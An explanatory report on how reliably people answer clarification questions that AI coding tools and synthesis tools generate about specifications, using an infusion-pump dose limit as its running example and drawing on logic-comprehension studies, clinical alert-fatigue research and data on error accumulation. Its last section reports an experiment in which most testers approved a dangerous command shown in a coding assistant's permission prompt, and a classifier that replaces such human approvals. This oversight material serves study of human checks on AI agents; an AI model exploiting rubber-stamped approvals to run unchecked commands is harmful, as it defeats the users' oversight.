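# Fatigue, framing and rubber-stamping when designers answer questions about a specification

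## What a specification question is and what its answer does

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Engineers often write it in logic so that a machine can check a design against it. But most specifications start as ordinary sentences, and an ordinary sentence often has several possible precise meanings. Each of these is a *reading* of the specification. Software that turns such sentences into logic or code must choose one reading, either by guessing or by asking the *designer*, the person or group whose intention the specification should express. A *specification question* is a question the software generates to find out which reading the designer intended.

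Asking is usually better than guessing, but the answers may be wrong. People answer less reliably when there are many questions, when time is short, when the wording favours one option, or when the system has already suggested a reply. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from medicine, software tools and decision research, because few experiments have tested specification questions directly.

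### A pump with four readings

Suppose a hospital orders an infusion pump for patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), in which the patient presses a button for a dose of painkiller. One requirement is that the pump must never deliver more than 10 mg in an hour. U.S. Pharmacist's *Pearls and Pitfalls of Patient-Controlled Analgesia* lists an hourly or 4-hour dose limit among the usual PCA settings.

"An hour" could mean a clock hour, such as 1:00 to 2:00, or any stretch of 60 minutes. On the clock-hour reading, the pump must not deliver more than 10 mg in any clock hour. On the rolling reading, it must not deliver more than 10 mg in any 60 minutes, whenever they begin. If the pump delivers 10 mg at 1:59 and another 10 mg at 2:01, it satisfies the clock-hour reading, because the hours from 1:00 and 2:00 contain 10 mg each. But it violates the rolling reading, because the 60 minutes from 1:30 contain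 20 mg.

A nurse can also trigger a dose, and the sentence leaves open whether that dose counts towards the 10 mg. Two ways of measuring the hour and two ways of treating the nurse's dose make four readings.

The readings differ in strictness. Any pump that meets the rolling limit also meets the clock-hour limit, because each clock hour is one of the stretches the rolling limit covers. A limit that counts nurse doses is also stricter than one that leaves them out. If the designer ends up with a reading that is too loose, the pump can overdose a patient; if the reading is too strict, the pump withholds pain relief that the hospital meant to allow.

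Both ambiguities have counterparts in real pumps. In Hospira's *Lifecare PCA Operating Manual*, the dose limit applies to a rolling period made up of discrete 6-minute blocks. This differs slightly from the rolling reading, because whether two doses 57 minutes apart fall within the same period depends on how the software treats the block in progress. The manual's definition of the limit covers PCA doses and continuous delivery but does not mention a dose from a clinician. The *Open PCA Pump Requirements* have separate use cases for a bolus (a single dose given at once) that the patient requests and one that a clinician requests, so anyone who adds an hourly limit has to decide whether it covers both.

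### The question-and-answer loop

A system that asks about such a requirement works through a loop, which Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, write out as an algorithm for multiple-choice questions:

1. The system lists candidate readings.
2. It finds a case on which some of them disagree.
3. It turns that case into a question for the designer.
4. The designer answers, and the system discards every reading that conflicts with the answer.
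5. If more than one reading survives, the system returns to step 2. Otherwise it builds on the survivor.

For the pump, two cases are enough.

| Reading | Patient gets 10 mg at 1:59 and 10 mg at 2:01 | Patient gets 6 mg at 1:10, nurse gives 6 mg at 1:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock hour, nurse doses count | allowed | forbidden |
| Clock hour, nurse doses do not count | allowed | allowed |
| Rolling 60 minutes, nurse doses count | forbidden | forbidden |
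| Rolling 60 minutes, nurse doses do not count | forbidden | allowed |

If the designer says the pump must not allow the first case, that rules out both clock-hour readings. If the designer then forbids the second case too, only the rolling limit that counts nurse doses remains. Each answer here halves the number of remaining readings. In general, k independent two-way ambiguities produce 2^k readings, and resolving them takes at least k two-option questions.

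The first two steps are harder for a machine than the table suggests, because it has to find the possible readings itself. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, generate them by exploiting the randomness of language models. Their tool, VeriMed, has a model translate the same sentence into logic five times. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values can satisfy a set of logical formulas, then compares the translations in pairs. For each pair, it searches for a situation that one translation allows and the other forbids. If none exists, the two translations express the same reading, even if they are written differently. If one does exist, the solver returns it as a concrete example. In their illustration, about the temperature range of dialysis fluid, three readings differ only at exactly 33°C and exactly 40°C,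 because the sentence does not specify whether the range includes its endpoints.

Hall and Eiers tested VeriMed on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, and 12 of them produced more than one reading. In these cases, the language model rewrites the requirement until its translations agree, and the user reviews the result instead of choosing between readings. The translations came to agree for all 12, but only the user's review can establish whether they match what the user meant.

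Kiro, a coding environment from Amazon, does ask questions. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, the software samples several translations of a sentence, groups those that are logically equivalent, and measures how widely the samples scatter across the groups. If they scatter little, Kiro adopts the most common reading without asking. If they scatter widely, it rejects the translation, and the sentence needs rewording. If the scatter is in between, Kiro finds where the two leading readings diverge and asks a question about the difference.

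For the pump, this means that if nearly every sample used the clock hour, the designer might never learn that the rolling reading existed. If all four readings appeared in the samples, the question would contrast only two of them, and the intended one could be missing. A meaning that no sample produces, such as Hospira's 6-minute blocks, cannot become an option.

### Why a later proof does not catch a wrong answer

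Suppose the designer has the rolling limit in mind but misreads the question about 1:59 and 2:01 and replies that the pump may allow it. The system then discards the rolling readings, and engineers build a pump to the clock-hour specification. A verification tool correctly proves that the pump never delivers more than 10 mg in any clock hour, but the pump can still deliver 20 mg in two minutes.

A proof of this kind checks whether the pump meets the specification. The specification depends partly on the designer's answer, so the proof does not test that answer. Hall and Eiers likewise note that when a tool silently chooses an interpretation, verification can succeed against the wrong specification.

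Checks on the specification itself are of limited help. VeriMed checks whether all the requirements can hold together, whether the condition that triggers a requirement can ever arise, whether a device could break the requirement, and whether the other requirements already imply it. A clock-hour limit on its own passes all four checks, and so does a rolling one. Hall and Eiers also made 256 deliberate alterations to requirements, and VeriMed detected 249 of them by comparing each altered requirement with a reference model. If a wrong answer had shaped the reference model, the error would have counted as correct.

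A wrong answer sometimes comes to light because it conflicts with another requirement. Suppose the hospital also requires that a nurse can always give 8 mg. If the limit counts nurse doses, the two rules conflict once the patient has received more than 2 mg within the hour. Kiro looks for such conflicts and asks the user which rule should take precedence. It also generates sample behaviours that the specification allows or forbids, and asks about the surprising ones. For example, it might ask the designer whether 20 mg in two minutes is acceptable. A language model decides which samples are surprising, because there would otherwise be too many to show. In both cases, fixing the mistake still depends on another answer from the same designer. Kiro's developers accept this, because they say only the user can settle whether a specification is correct.

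### How current tools ask

Spec Kit is an open-source toolkit with which a coding assistant drafts a specification before it writes code. Its launch post, GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), describes the same division of labour, in which the AI generates the documents and the user ensures that they are right. Spec Kit's clarify command is meant to help the user do that, although answering its questions may affect how carefully the user checks afterwards.

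The command presents at most five questions per session, one at a time. It ranks candidate questions by the impact of the answer multiplied by the uncertainty about it, and leaves low-impact details to the planning stage. According to a guide on the documentation host Mintlify, each multiple-choice question comes with a recommended option and a short argument for it, which the user can accept by typing "yes". A copy of the command's template, *speckit clarify*, instructs the assistant to display the recommendation prominently at the top. The guide also advises users to accept recommendations "unless you have specific constraints". It says the recommendations are based on industry practice, patterns in similar projects, lower risk, and fit with the existing specification. The first three concern what designers tend to want, but the question is meant to discover a specific constraint, the hospital's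 intention about nurse doses.

Recommending an answer is common elsewhere too. Trail of Bits' *ask questions if underspecified*, the security firm's instructions for coding assistants, tells them to ask one to five questions in the first pass, multiple choice where possible, with the recommended choice in bold. GitHub's *Community Presets* includes an add-on that attaches a recommendation and reasoning to every clarify question. Outside contributors write these add-ons, and GitHub's maintainers do not review the code.

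Kiro instead turns each finding into a question with two answers. Option A always comes first and keeps the requirement as it stands, while option B changes it. Neither is labelled "recommended" in Kiro's description. Here, *suggested answer* means any option that a system marks as recommended, preselects or lists first, so Kiro's option A is one. The user can also let a language model choose, in which case the designer takes no part in step 4. Kiro's product documentation, *Analyze Requirements*, describes a somewhat looser format, in which the user selects a suggested fix, types a custom answer, or dismisses the question if the ambiguity is deliberate.

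General coding assistants also have question tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents one called AskUserQuestion. Each call can contain one to four questions, with two to four options per question, but this does not limit how many calls Claude can make. Anthropic warns that the options will not always cover what users want, and leaves it to the application to offer a free-text "Other". Subagents, to which Claude delegates parts of a task, cannot use the tool.

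Some assistants ask only at certain stages. *Structured Input Showdown*, a blog comparison, reports that OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor restrict structured questions to plan mode, in which the assistant plans before changing any code. Change notes for *Agent IDE*, a modified version of Codex, contain the same restriction and an instruction to act first and work from assumptions in the default mode.

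### How often models ask at all

Models measured without such tools and prompts seldom ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. The models typically gave a direct answer more than 95% of the time, and the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. But when asked outright whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60 to 80% of the time. These rates may not hold for current coding assistants, because the models were old by the standards of late 2026 (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest) and trivia questions are not specifications.

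In *Ambig-SWE*, a study closer to this report's subject, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed detail from 500 software issues and gave the shortened versions to coding agents. None of the models asked questions unless the prompt told them to. Performance was up to 74% higher when the prompt required questions than when the models asked none. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 could tell incomplete tasks from complete ones with notable accuracy (89% and 84%).

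The benefit in that experiment depends on an unusually good respondent. The "user" was another language model, GPT-4o, which was given the full issue and replied that it did not have the information whenever the issue lacked it. It had no deadline and no other work. The 74% therefore indicates what questions can achieve when the answers are close to faultless. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* suggests a non-interactive mode for evaluations but allows that more clarification may be desirable in actual use, where the respondent is a person.

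### Where human answers fail in the loop

*Alert fatigue* means that people pay less attention to warnings or prompts, or respond to them less, as they accumulate. Step 5 contributes to it because every return to step 2 adds a question. A designer who reaches the question about the nurse's dose after a dozen others may read it less carefully than the first.

A *framing effect* occurs when people choose differently because the same options are presented differently. Framing effects arise at step 3, where the system puts a case into words. "Should the pump refuse a patient in pain at 2:01?" and "Should the pump allow 20 mg within two minutes?" can describe the same case but lead a designer to decide it differently.

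*Automation bias* means following an automated suggestion instead of checking the evidence oneself. It affects the first half of step 4, where the designer should add up the doses and compare the total with what the hospital wants. A designer with this bias accepts the suggested answer without doing that work.

*Rubber-stamping* is accepting a suggested answer without judging whether it is right. It also happens in step 4, but its effect comes when the system discards readings based on its own suggestion and the record shows a decision by the designer.

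## How often a fresh designer answers correctly, and what one wrong answer costs

A designer can pick the wrong reading without being tired, hurried or nudged. The *error rate* is the probability that an answer does not match what the designer intended. A fresh designer's error rate is the baseline, which fatigue and framing can raise. Nobody appears to have measured this baseline for engineers answering questions about their own specifications. The nearest evidence comes from people who judged, read or wrote specifications in logic, and from students who answered generated questions about programs that someone else had described.

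### Approving a finished specification

A tool can skip the detailed questions, show the designer a finished specification and ask whether it is right. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people answer that question. The specifications used signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for statements such as "the speed stays below 2 between seconds 5 and 10". The researchers recruited 62 adults from a volunteer pool at MIT and from research groups in formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems.

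Each participant judged 30 cases from a simplified game of capture the flag. Each case showed the starting positions and a specification for the blue team's moves. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win, that no plan could meet it, or that some plan could meet it and still let blue lose. They practised beforehand with feedback and earned money for each correct answer.

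Participants were right 45% of the time on average (standard deviation 20 percentage points), while random guessing among three answers would give 33%. They did fairly well when the specification was valid, but gave more wrong answers than right ones when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although the question was about all plans. Someone approving the clock-hour limit for the pump could make the same mistake by picturing an ordinary hour with 10 mg in it and never thinking of doses at 1:59 and 2:01.

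Unfamiliar symbols do not explain the errors. Some cases showed the raw formula, some an indented English version and some a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the field were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The other 49 were only very slightly more confident when they were right. Asking designers how sure they are would therefore do little to show which answers to distrust.

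Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve on this with active learning, in which people practise instead of only reading. Average accuracy was 65%, and they found no significant difference between participants who had active learning, those who had it with feedback, and those who had neither.

Designers would probably do better than 45% on specification questions. The game had unfamiliar rules, and a correct answer required reasoning about every possible plan, whereas a designer asked about 1:59 and 2:01 has only one case to consider. The bias towards approval seems more likely to carry over, because it concerns how people check rules in general. To counter it, Siu and colleagues suggest showing several specifications and asking which one is valid, much like a multiple-choice question.

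### Typical misreadings

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misunderstand linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL formulas specify what holds in a sequence of states, whether always, eventually, in the next state, or until something else happens. A first round with 90 students produced the survey questions. Three more rounds tested those questions on 57 students from a later run of the same logic course, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their thinking aloud.

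| Task | Errors, 57 students | Errors, 29 researchers | Errors, 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Decide whether one sequence satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |

Greenman and colleagues report the percentages for writing and explaining. The percentages for judging a sequence are calculated from their counts of answers that showed a misconception, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher.

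Leaving out "always" was the most common error when participants wrote formulas, and they made a similar mistake when reading them. The formula "if the red light is on, it is on three states later" applies only to the starting state unless it begins with "always", but many participants read it as a rule for every state. With the same error in a pump specification, "refuse a request when the limit has been reached" would apply only at the moment someone switches the pump on.

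Students also misread "until". In LTL, "the pump stays locked until a nurse enters the code" is true only if a nurse eventually enters the code. About half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud, believed such a formula would hold even if the second event never happened.

Researchers made subtler mistakes. They wrote four formulas as if "eventually" picked out the first state in which something happens. One of these was meant to require that the red light be on in exactly one state, but it required only that the light eventually be on and then stay off forever, so the light could go on and off many times before that.

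These results support asking about concrete cases, since people judged a single sequence much more reliably than they wrote or explained a formula. However, when Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found signs that participants had more trouble spotting a sequence that broke a formula than recognising one that satisfied it. The students also came from one course at one university, and none of the participants was checking a formula for a system they had to build.

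### How Socrates builds a question

With multiple-choice questions, the designer doesn't have to deal with the logic at all. Barnaby and colleagues built a tool, Socrates, that generates these questions by running the question-and-answer loop on a list of candidate programs. The candidates could also be readings of a specification, so the pump can be the example here.

A question in Socrates has the form Q = (φ, ψ₁, …, ψₖ). The *precondition* φ describes a situation, and each *postcondition* ψᵢ describes one possible behavior in that situation. A candidate P matches answer i if its output satisfies ψᵢ whenever its input satisfies φ, which is the Hoare triple {φ} P {ψᵢ}. For the pump, φ could be "the patient gets 10 mg at 1:59 and requests another 10 mg at 2:01", with ψ₁ "the pump delivers the second dose" and ψ₂ "the pump refuses it".

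A valid question must meet two conditions:

- **Mutual exclusion:** no remaining candidate matches two answers.
- **Coverage:** every remaining candidate matches at least one answer.

Each candidate then falls under exactly one answer, so the designer's choice determines which candidates to discard. But the answers cover only the candidates still on the list. If the intended reading is missing, a valid question may have no answer that the designer agrees with.

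Among valid questions, Socrates prefers those that remove many candidates. If H is the set of remaining candidates and Hᵢ the subset that matches answer i, the *disambiguation power* of a question is

DP(Q) = 1 − maxᵢ |Hᵢ| / |H|.

Disambiguation power is the share of candidates that a question is certain to remove, whichever answer the user gives. The question about 1:59 and 2:01 splits the pump's four readings into two groups of two, so its disambiguation power is 1/2.

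Long questions are hard to understand, so Socrates also penalizes complexity. It looks for the question with the highest value of DP(Q) − λ·C(Q), where C(Q) measures complexity, for instance by counting the elementary conditions in φ and the answers, and λ weights the penalty. To keep the search manageable, the tool chooses the precondition first and then at most four answers. The language model GPT-4o then translates the result into English. Nothing verifies that translation, though Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk of a mistake negligible.

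A single question to settle both of the pump's ambiguities would describe a day on which both test cases occur, several hours apart, and offer the four combinations of outcomes as answers. Its disambiguation power would be 3/4, but it would contain 12 elementary conditions (four in the situation and two in each answer), compared with four in the question about 1:59 and 2:01. The longer question scores higher only if λ is below about 0.03.

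The tool's builders choose λ, and it does not estimate how often people err. A designer would care instead about which approach is more likely to end with the intended reading. If people answer each short question wrongly 5% of the time, they get both right about 90% of the time (0.95²). The long question is then better if people get it wrong less than about 10% of the time. Experiments would have to show whether they do.

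### The Socrates user study

Barnaby and colleagues tested their questions on 18 computer science students who had programming experience but did not know the tool. They compared these questions with input-output questions, in which the user works out what the program should produce for a given input, for example by typing a table or selecting objects in a photo. Each student worked in three of four domains and completed one task with each type of question in each domain. Sessions lasted less than 45 minutes, partly to limit fatigue, so the results are a reasonable measure of how fresh respondents perform.

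| Domain | Multiple choice, correct | Input-output, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Table transformations | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| JSON transformations (nested data) | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% |

The overall difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.00004), and multiple choice did not take longer on average. Errors on input-output questions were often slips in tedious work. One student counted two messages where there were three, and others overlooked a half-hidden bicycle in a photo. Greenman and colleagues' participants had judged concrete cases well, but those cases were tiny and needed only a yes or no. A case is probably easy to judge when it is small and the designer only has to accept or reject it, like the two doses at 1:59 and 2:01.

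A wrong multiple-choice answer is harder to learn from than a wrong output table. Barnaby and colleagues point out that a wrong selection shows none of the reasoning behind it, while a wrong table often shows where the person made the mistake.

The accuracy figures need some caution because, with 18 students and three domains each, only about 13 or 14 people contributed to each row. The students also answered for an imaginary user, whose goal they knew from a short description and an example. A real designer knows more about the goal and should make fewer comprehension errors, but may never have considered the case in question, so there may be no settled intention for the answer to match.

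### What errors cost over a session

Socrates found the intended program in all 157 benchmark tasks, while the rival tools failed on roughly 15 to 25% of them. For every tool, an oracle that always answers correctly took the place of a human user. The rivals failed mainly because they compare programs only on a fixed set of inputs, and programs that agree on those inputs can still differ on others. The proof that Socrates finds the right program also assumes correct answers. This assumption is common. For example, *Synthesizing Queries via Interactive Sketching* (2019), which describes another interactive tool, states its guarantee "assuming the user answers correctly".

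If a designer answers each question wrongly with probability e, errors are independent, and every wrong answer discards the intended reading, then that reading remains after k questions with probability (1 − e)ᵏ.

The next table applies this formula to the accuracies from the user study and the average number of rounds in the oracle runs. The survival probabilities are calculated from Barnaby and colleagues' figures, and their paper does not report them.

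| Domain | Rounds, multiple choice | Survival, multiple choice | Rounds, input-output | Survival, input-output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table transformations | 4.4 | 75% | 5.1 | 48% |
| JSON transformations | 5.6 | 25% | 2.6 | 20% |
| Image editing | 4.1 | 60% | 3.7 | 13% |
| Image search | 4.0 | 73% | 4.5 | 8% |

So a tool with perfect accuracy in its benchmarks might lose the intended program in a quarter of sessions on tables and three quarters of sessions on JSON. Multiple choice still does better in every domain, but most of its advantage disappears on JSON because Socrates needs about twice as many questions there.

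These figures depend heavily on the independence assumption. If a few people make most of the mistakes, more sessions contain no mistakes. In the extreme case, where 22% of people get every JSON question wrong and everyone else gets every question right, the intended program survives in 78% of sessions instead of 25%. The range is narrower for table transformations. The expected number of errors per session is about 0.27, so the intended program must survive in roughly 73% to 94% of sessions, however the errors cluster.

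Even small error rates add up over several questions. At the overall accuracy of 88.5%, the chance of keeping the intended reading drops below one half at the sixth question. A 95% chance of keeping it over five questions would require an error rate of about 1% per question. These figures assume a constant error rate, but the rate may rise as the questions accumulate.

The formula also quantifies the trade-off between simpler questions and fewer questions. Barnaby and colleagues tested a version of Socrates that selected preconditions less carefully. Its preconditions were 33% less complex and its answers 39% less complex, but it needed about twice as many rounds. Based on the overall figures, people would have to answer about 94% of these simpler questions correctly, instead of 88.5%, to break even. The user study did not test the simpler questions.

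Later questions may not reveal that a wrong answer has ruled out the correct reading. A designer who has wrongly allowed the doses at 1:59 and 2:01 can still give a sensible answer about the nurse's dose. The harm depends on which reading remains. A pump that limits doses by clock hour, when it should limit them over any 60 minutes, can deliver a double dose, while a dialysis rule that is wrong only at exactly 33°C might never matter.

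### Lowering a reading's weight instead of discarding it

One wrong answer is enough to lose the intended reading only because the loop discards readings permanently. For questions with two possible answers, *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) compares this approach with one that keeps every reading and gives it a weight. After each answer, the software multiplies the weights of readings that agree with the answer by 1 − β and the weights of those that disagree by β, where β is an assumed error rate below one half. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.

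In the pump example with β = 0.1, the designer intends the rolling limit that counts nurse doses, and all four readings start at 25%. If the designer wrongly allows the doses at 1:59 and 2:01, the intended reading falls to 5%. A correct answer about the nurse's dose then raises it to 9%, but the clock-hour reading that counts nurse doses rises to 81%. If the software repeats the question about 1:59 and 2:01 and gets the correct answer, the two readings tie at 45%. A second correct answer to that question raises the intended reading to 81%.

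The software can recover from a wrong answer by asking extra questions. If the designer gives at most one wrong answer, the software could ask each of the pump's two questions twice and settle any disagreement by asking that question a third time, which takes at most five questions instead of two. Four questions would not always be enough. Each of the four readings would be compatible with five patterns of answers (all correct, or one wrong in any of four places), so telling the readings apart would require 20 different patterns, and only 16 exist.

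Nowak proves that, under certain conditions on the candidates and with a slightly randomised choice of questions, the probability of selecting the wrong candidate shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. The number needed grows only in proportion to log(N/δ), for N candidates and an acceptable failure probability δ. The proof requires the assumed error rate β to be larger than the true error rate, which must be below one half. The guarantee would not cover a tool that assumed 10% errors when people made 22%, as they did on the JSON questions.

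Program synthesis, in which software constructs programs from examples, uses similar methods. *Inductive Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data* (2020) describes how to choose the most probable program when some examples may be wrong, or the simplest program that conflicts with at most a fixed number of them. Handa (2021), in *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees*, works out when more examples make a correct result more likely. The chance of success depends on how well the method's scoring of mismatches fits the way errors arise.

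### When asking again helps

The simplest way to use these ideas is to repeat a question and take the majority answer. At the overall multiple-choice error rate of 11.5%, the majority of three independent answers is wrong about 3.7% of the time. The pump's intended reading would then have about a 93% chance of surviving both questions, up from 78%, but this would take six answers instead of two. On the JSON questions, asking everything three times would raise the intended reading's chance of surviving from about 25% to 47% and lengthen a session to about 17 questions.

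These gains depend on each repeated answer being independent of the others, which Nowak explicitly assumes for both majority voting and weighting. For a person, the assumption holds best for slips. A designer who misread 2:01 as 3:01 will probably read it correctly the next time. The assumption fails for misconceptions, which Greenman and colleagues distinguish from mistakes, because someone with the wrong idea of what "until" means is likely to give the same wrong answer every time.

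Repeating a wrong answer does more harm because the software counts the same error twice. If the pump's designer wrongly allows the doses at 1:59 and 2:01 a second time, the weight of the intended reading falls from 5% to about 0.6%.

Suppose the 11.5% error rate were half misconceptions and half slips. Repeating each question endlessly would remove the slips but leave an error rate of nearly 6%, and over 4.4 questions about 23% of sessions would still lose the intended reading. The real split is unknown because Barnaby and colleagues did not repeat their questions.

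Answers from different people may not be independent either. Of Greenman and colleagues' 11 students, 9 shared the same misconception about "until", so a majority vote would have given the wrong meaning. A misleading question can also lead a whole group to the same wrong answer, because everyone reads the same words.

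## How answers change as the number of questions grows

The survival figures for Socrates depend on the assumption that people answer the fifth question as reliably as the first. If the error rate rises with the number of questions, each extra question is worth less than the one before, and at some point a tool would do better to stop asking. The evidence on whether this happens comes from people who respond to other kinds of prompts all day, mostly clinicians and programmers.

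### Overload and desensitisation

Medical record software shows clinicians drug warnings and reminders about care that is due. Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of these alerts, and the usual explanation is alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two mechanisms that the term covers.

*Overload* means people receive more prompts than they have time or attention to sort through. If overload explains the overrides, clinicians should respond less when many prompts arrive together, when their work is complicated, and when many of the prompts are useless. The same clinician should respond well again on a quiet day.

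*Desensitisation* means that people get used to a prompt because they keep seeing it. If this happens, responses to a new prompt should be best just after launch and weaken later, even if the workload never changes.

Overload makes the pump's designer answer the question about the nurse's dose worse when it arrives among a dozen others, especially if most of those are trivial. Desensitisation builds up across projects, so the designer answers worse in the tenth project with the tool than in the first, even if each project involves only two questions.

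### Alerts in primary care

Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. In that time the software issued about 1.27 million reminders, such as to offer a flu vaccine, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The reminders are more informative, because clinicians accepted less than 1% of the drug warnings and that rate had little room to fall.

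Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). This is a relative fall, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept about 14% at four and 10% at five. About a quarter of the reminders repeated one the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and each increase of five percentage points in that share was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate.

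Both results fit overload, but the number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no detectable difference, which fits it less well. The 30% compares different clinicians, not the first and fourth reminders in a visit, so it cannot serve as the rate at which one person's answers get worse. Clinicians whose patients trigger many reminders may have sicker patients, for whom routine screening can wait. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of conditions, but clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, not fewer, which suggests that some confounding remained.

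Part of the effect of repeats presumably comes from clinicians who had already made up their minds and saw no reason to reconsider. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode later copies for the same patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it the first time. A designer who gets the same specification question twice may likewise repeat the earlier answer from memory.

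To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly launched reminders and the monthly responses of 46 clinicians. Responses to only one reminder peaked early and then fell. That reminder was for flu vaccination in older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. This is rather weak evidence against desensitisation, because six reminders are few and the clinicians, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, were already thoroughly used to them when the new ones launched.

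A trial that followed a single alert for longer did find a decline in responses. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) tracked 178 physicians randomly assigned to receive alerts about a clinical trial that was recruiting patients. Over 36 weeks, their response rate fell by 2.7% per time period. According to Health Data Management's *Study*, a trade-press report on the trial, a period was two weeks, and the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% overall. Every physician in the analysis received the alerts, so there is no comparison group, and some physicians may have responded less because they had already considered their eligible patients. If the decline was desensitisation, it was slow enough that it would hardly show within one session of questions, though it could matter to someone who uses the same tool for a year.

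Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, found that physicians responded less to an alert after seeing many reminders over the previous 90 days, a pattern that neither mechanism quite describes. The alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression, and the study covered 55,649 visits to 418 physicians at UCLA's health system. Physicians who had seen more than 720 reminders of any kind in those 90 days were much less likely to respond than those who had seen fewer than 125 (odds ratio 0.38). If the second group responded half the time, the first would respond about 28% of the time. Other alerts in the same visit mattered less, with an odds ratio of 0.78 for three or more compared with none. The decline also had a threshold, since physicians with 125 to 333 recent reminders responded slightly more often than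 those with fewer.

If the same holds for designers, limiting questions per session addresses only part of the problem. Spec Kit asks at most five questions, but the designer may already have clicked through hundreds of warnings and permission requests from other tools that month.

Fatigue is not inevitable. Five family medicine clinics in the American Midwest issued 988,149 reminders between January 2006 and July 2012 without a decline in how often clinicians acted on them. Clinicians acted on 60%, including cases where they recorded that the patient declined or did not need the service. The odds of action rose by about 1% per month and by about 17% with each additional reminder in a visit, whereas acceptance in New York fell with each additional reminder. The clinics kept reminders very short, issued them only when the service was due, let clinicians respond when it suited them, and discussed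 each reminder with the physicians before introducing it. They later paid a small bonus for responding. Because the clinics used these measures together and had no comparison group, it is unclear which helped, and the evaluators included the chief medical officer of the company that licensed the system. Still, the contrast with New York suggests that the number of prompts does less harm when nearly all of them are worth answering.

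### Response rates and correct answers

Most of these figures measure whether clinicians responded, though ignoring a useless reminder is correct. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one included an explicit measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. Only three reported how often clinicians were right or wrong to override alerts.

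Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. Nobody has validated this measure yet, but it is easy to apply to specification questions, where an appropriate response is an answer that matches the designer's intention. Fatigue would then be a lasting rise in the error rate above that of a fresh designer. Response rates cannot show such a rise, because a designer who has stopped reading can still answer every question.

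### Permission prompts in a coding assistant

Programmers who use coding assistants face a similar stream of prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant, traditionally asked the user for permission before running a command that could change something. Anthropic's August 2026 product announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, includes an experiment on how carefully people read these prompts.

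A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew that the study involved coding and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command had no effect.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the dangerous command. An automated classifier, which Anthropic was about to use in place of most of the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had blocked. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after they had already seen 50 or more prompts.

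The fall from 17% to 5% is the most direct evidence that people check less as prompts accumulate within a session. But about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command even early on, so a cap on the number of prompts would have left most of the errors in place. The testers may have already been in the habit of approving when they started, much as the physicians in Murad and colleagues' study carried over the effects of earlier alerts.

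Tiredness may not explain the decline either. A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Ancker and colleagues mention a related effect called probability matching, in which people match how often they act on a signal to how often acting on it proves useful. Anthropic also does not report how many testers were in the early and late groups, or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If people who click quickly got through more prompts before the command appeared, the late group would contain more careless testers from the start.

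Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the announcement to argue for replacing manual approval with its own product. The setting was also artificial because the testers had no code of their own to lose, and some might have looked harder at a command that could wipe their own files. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

Data from actual use suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of the commands are probably safe. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than commands. But plans may also be wrong more often, and rejecting one is an ordinary way to ask for changes. A plan is more like a specification question than a command is, because plans and specification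 questions both concern what the user wants. The 39% rejection rate therefore gives some reason to hope that designers would read the questions.

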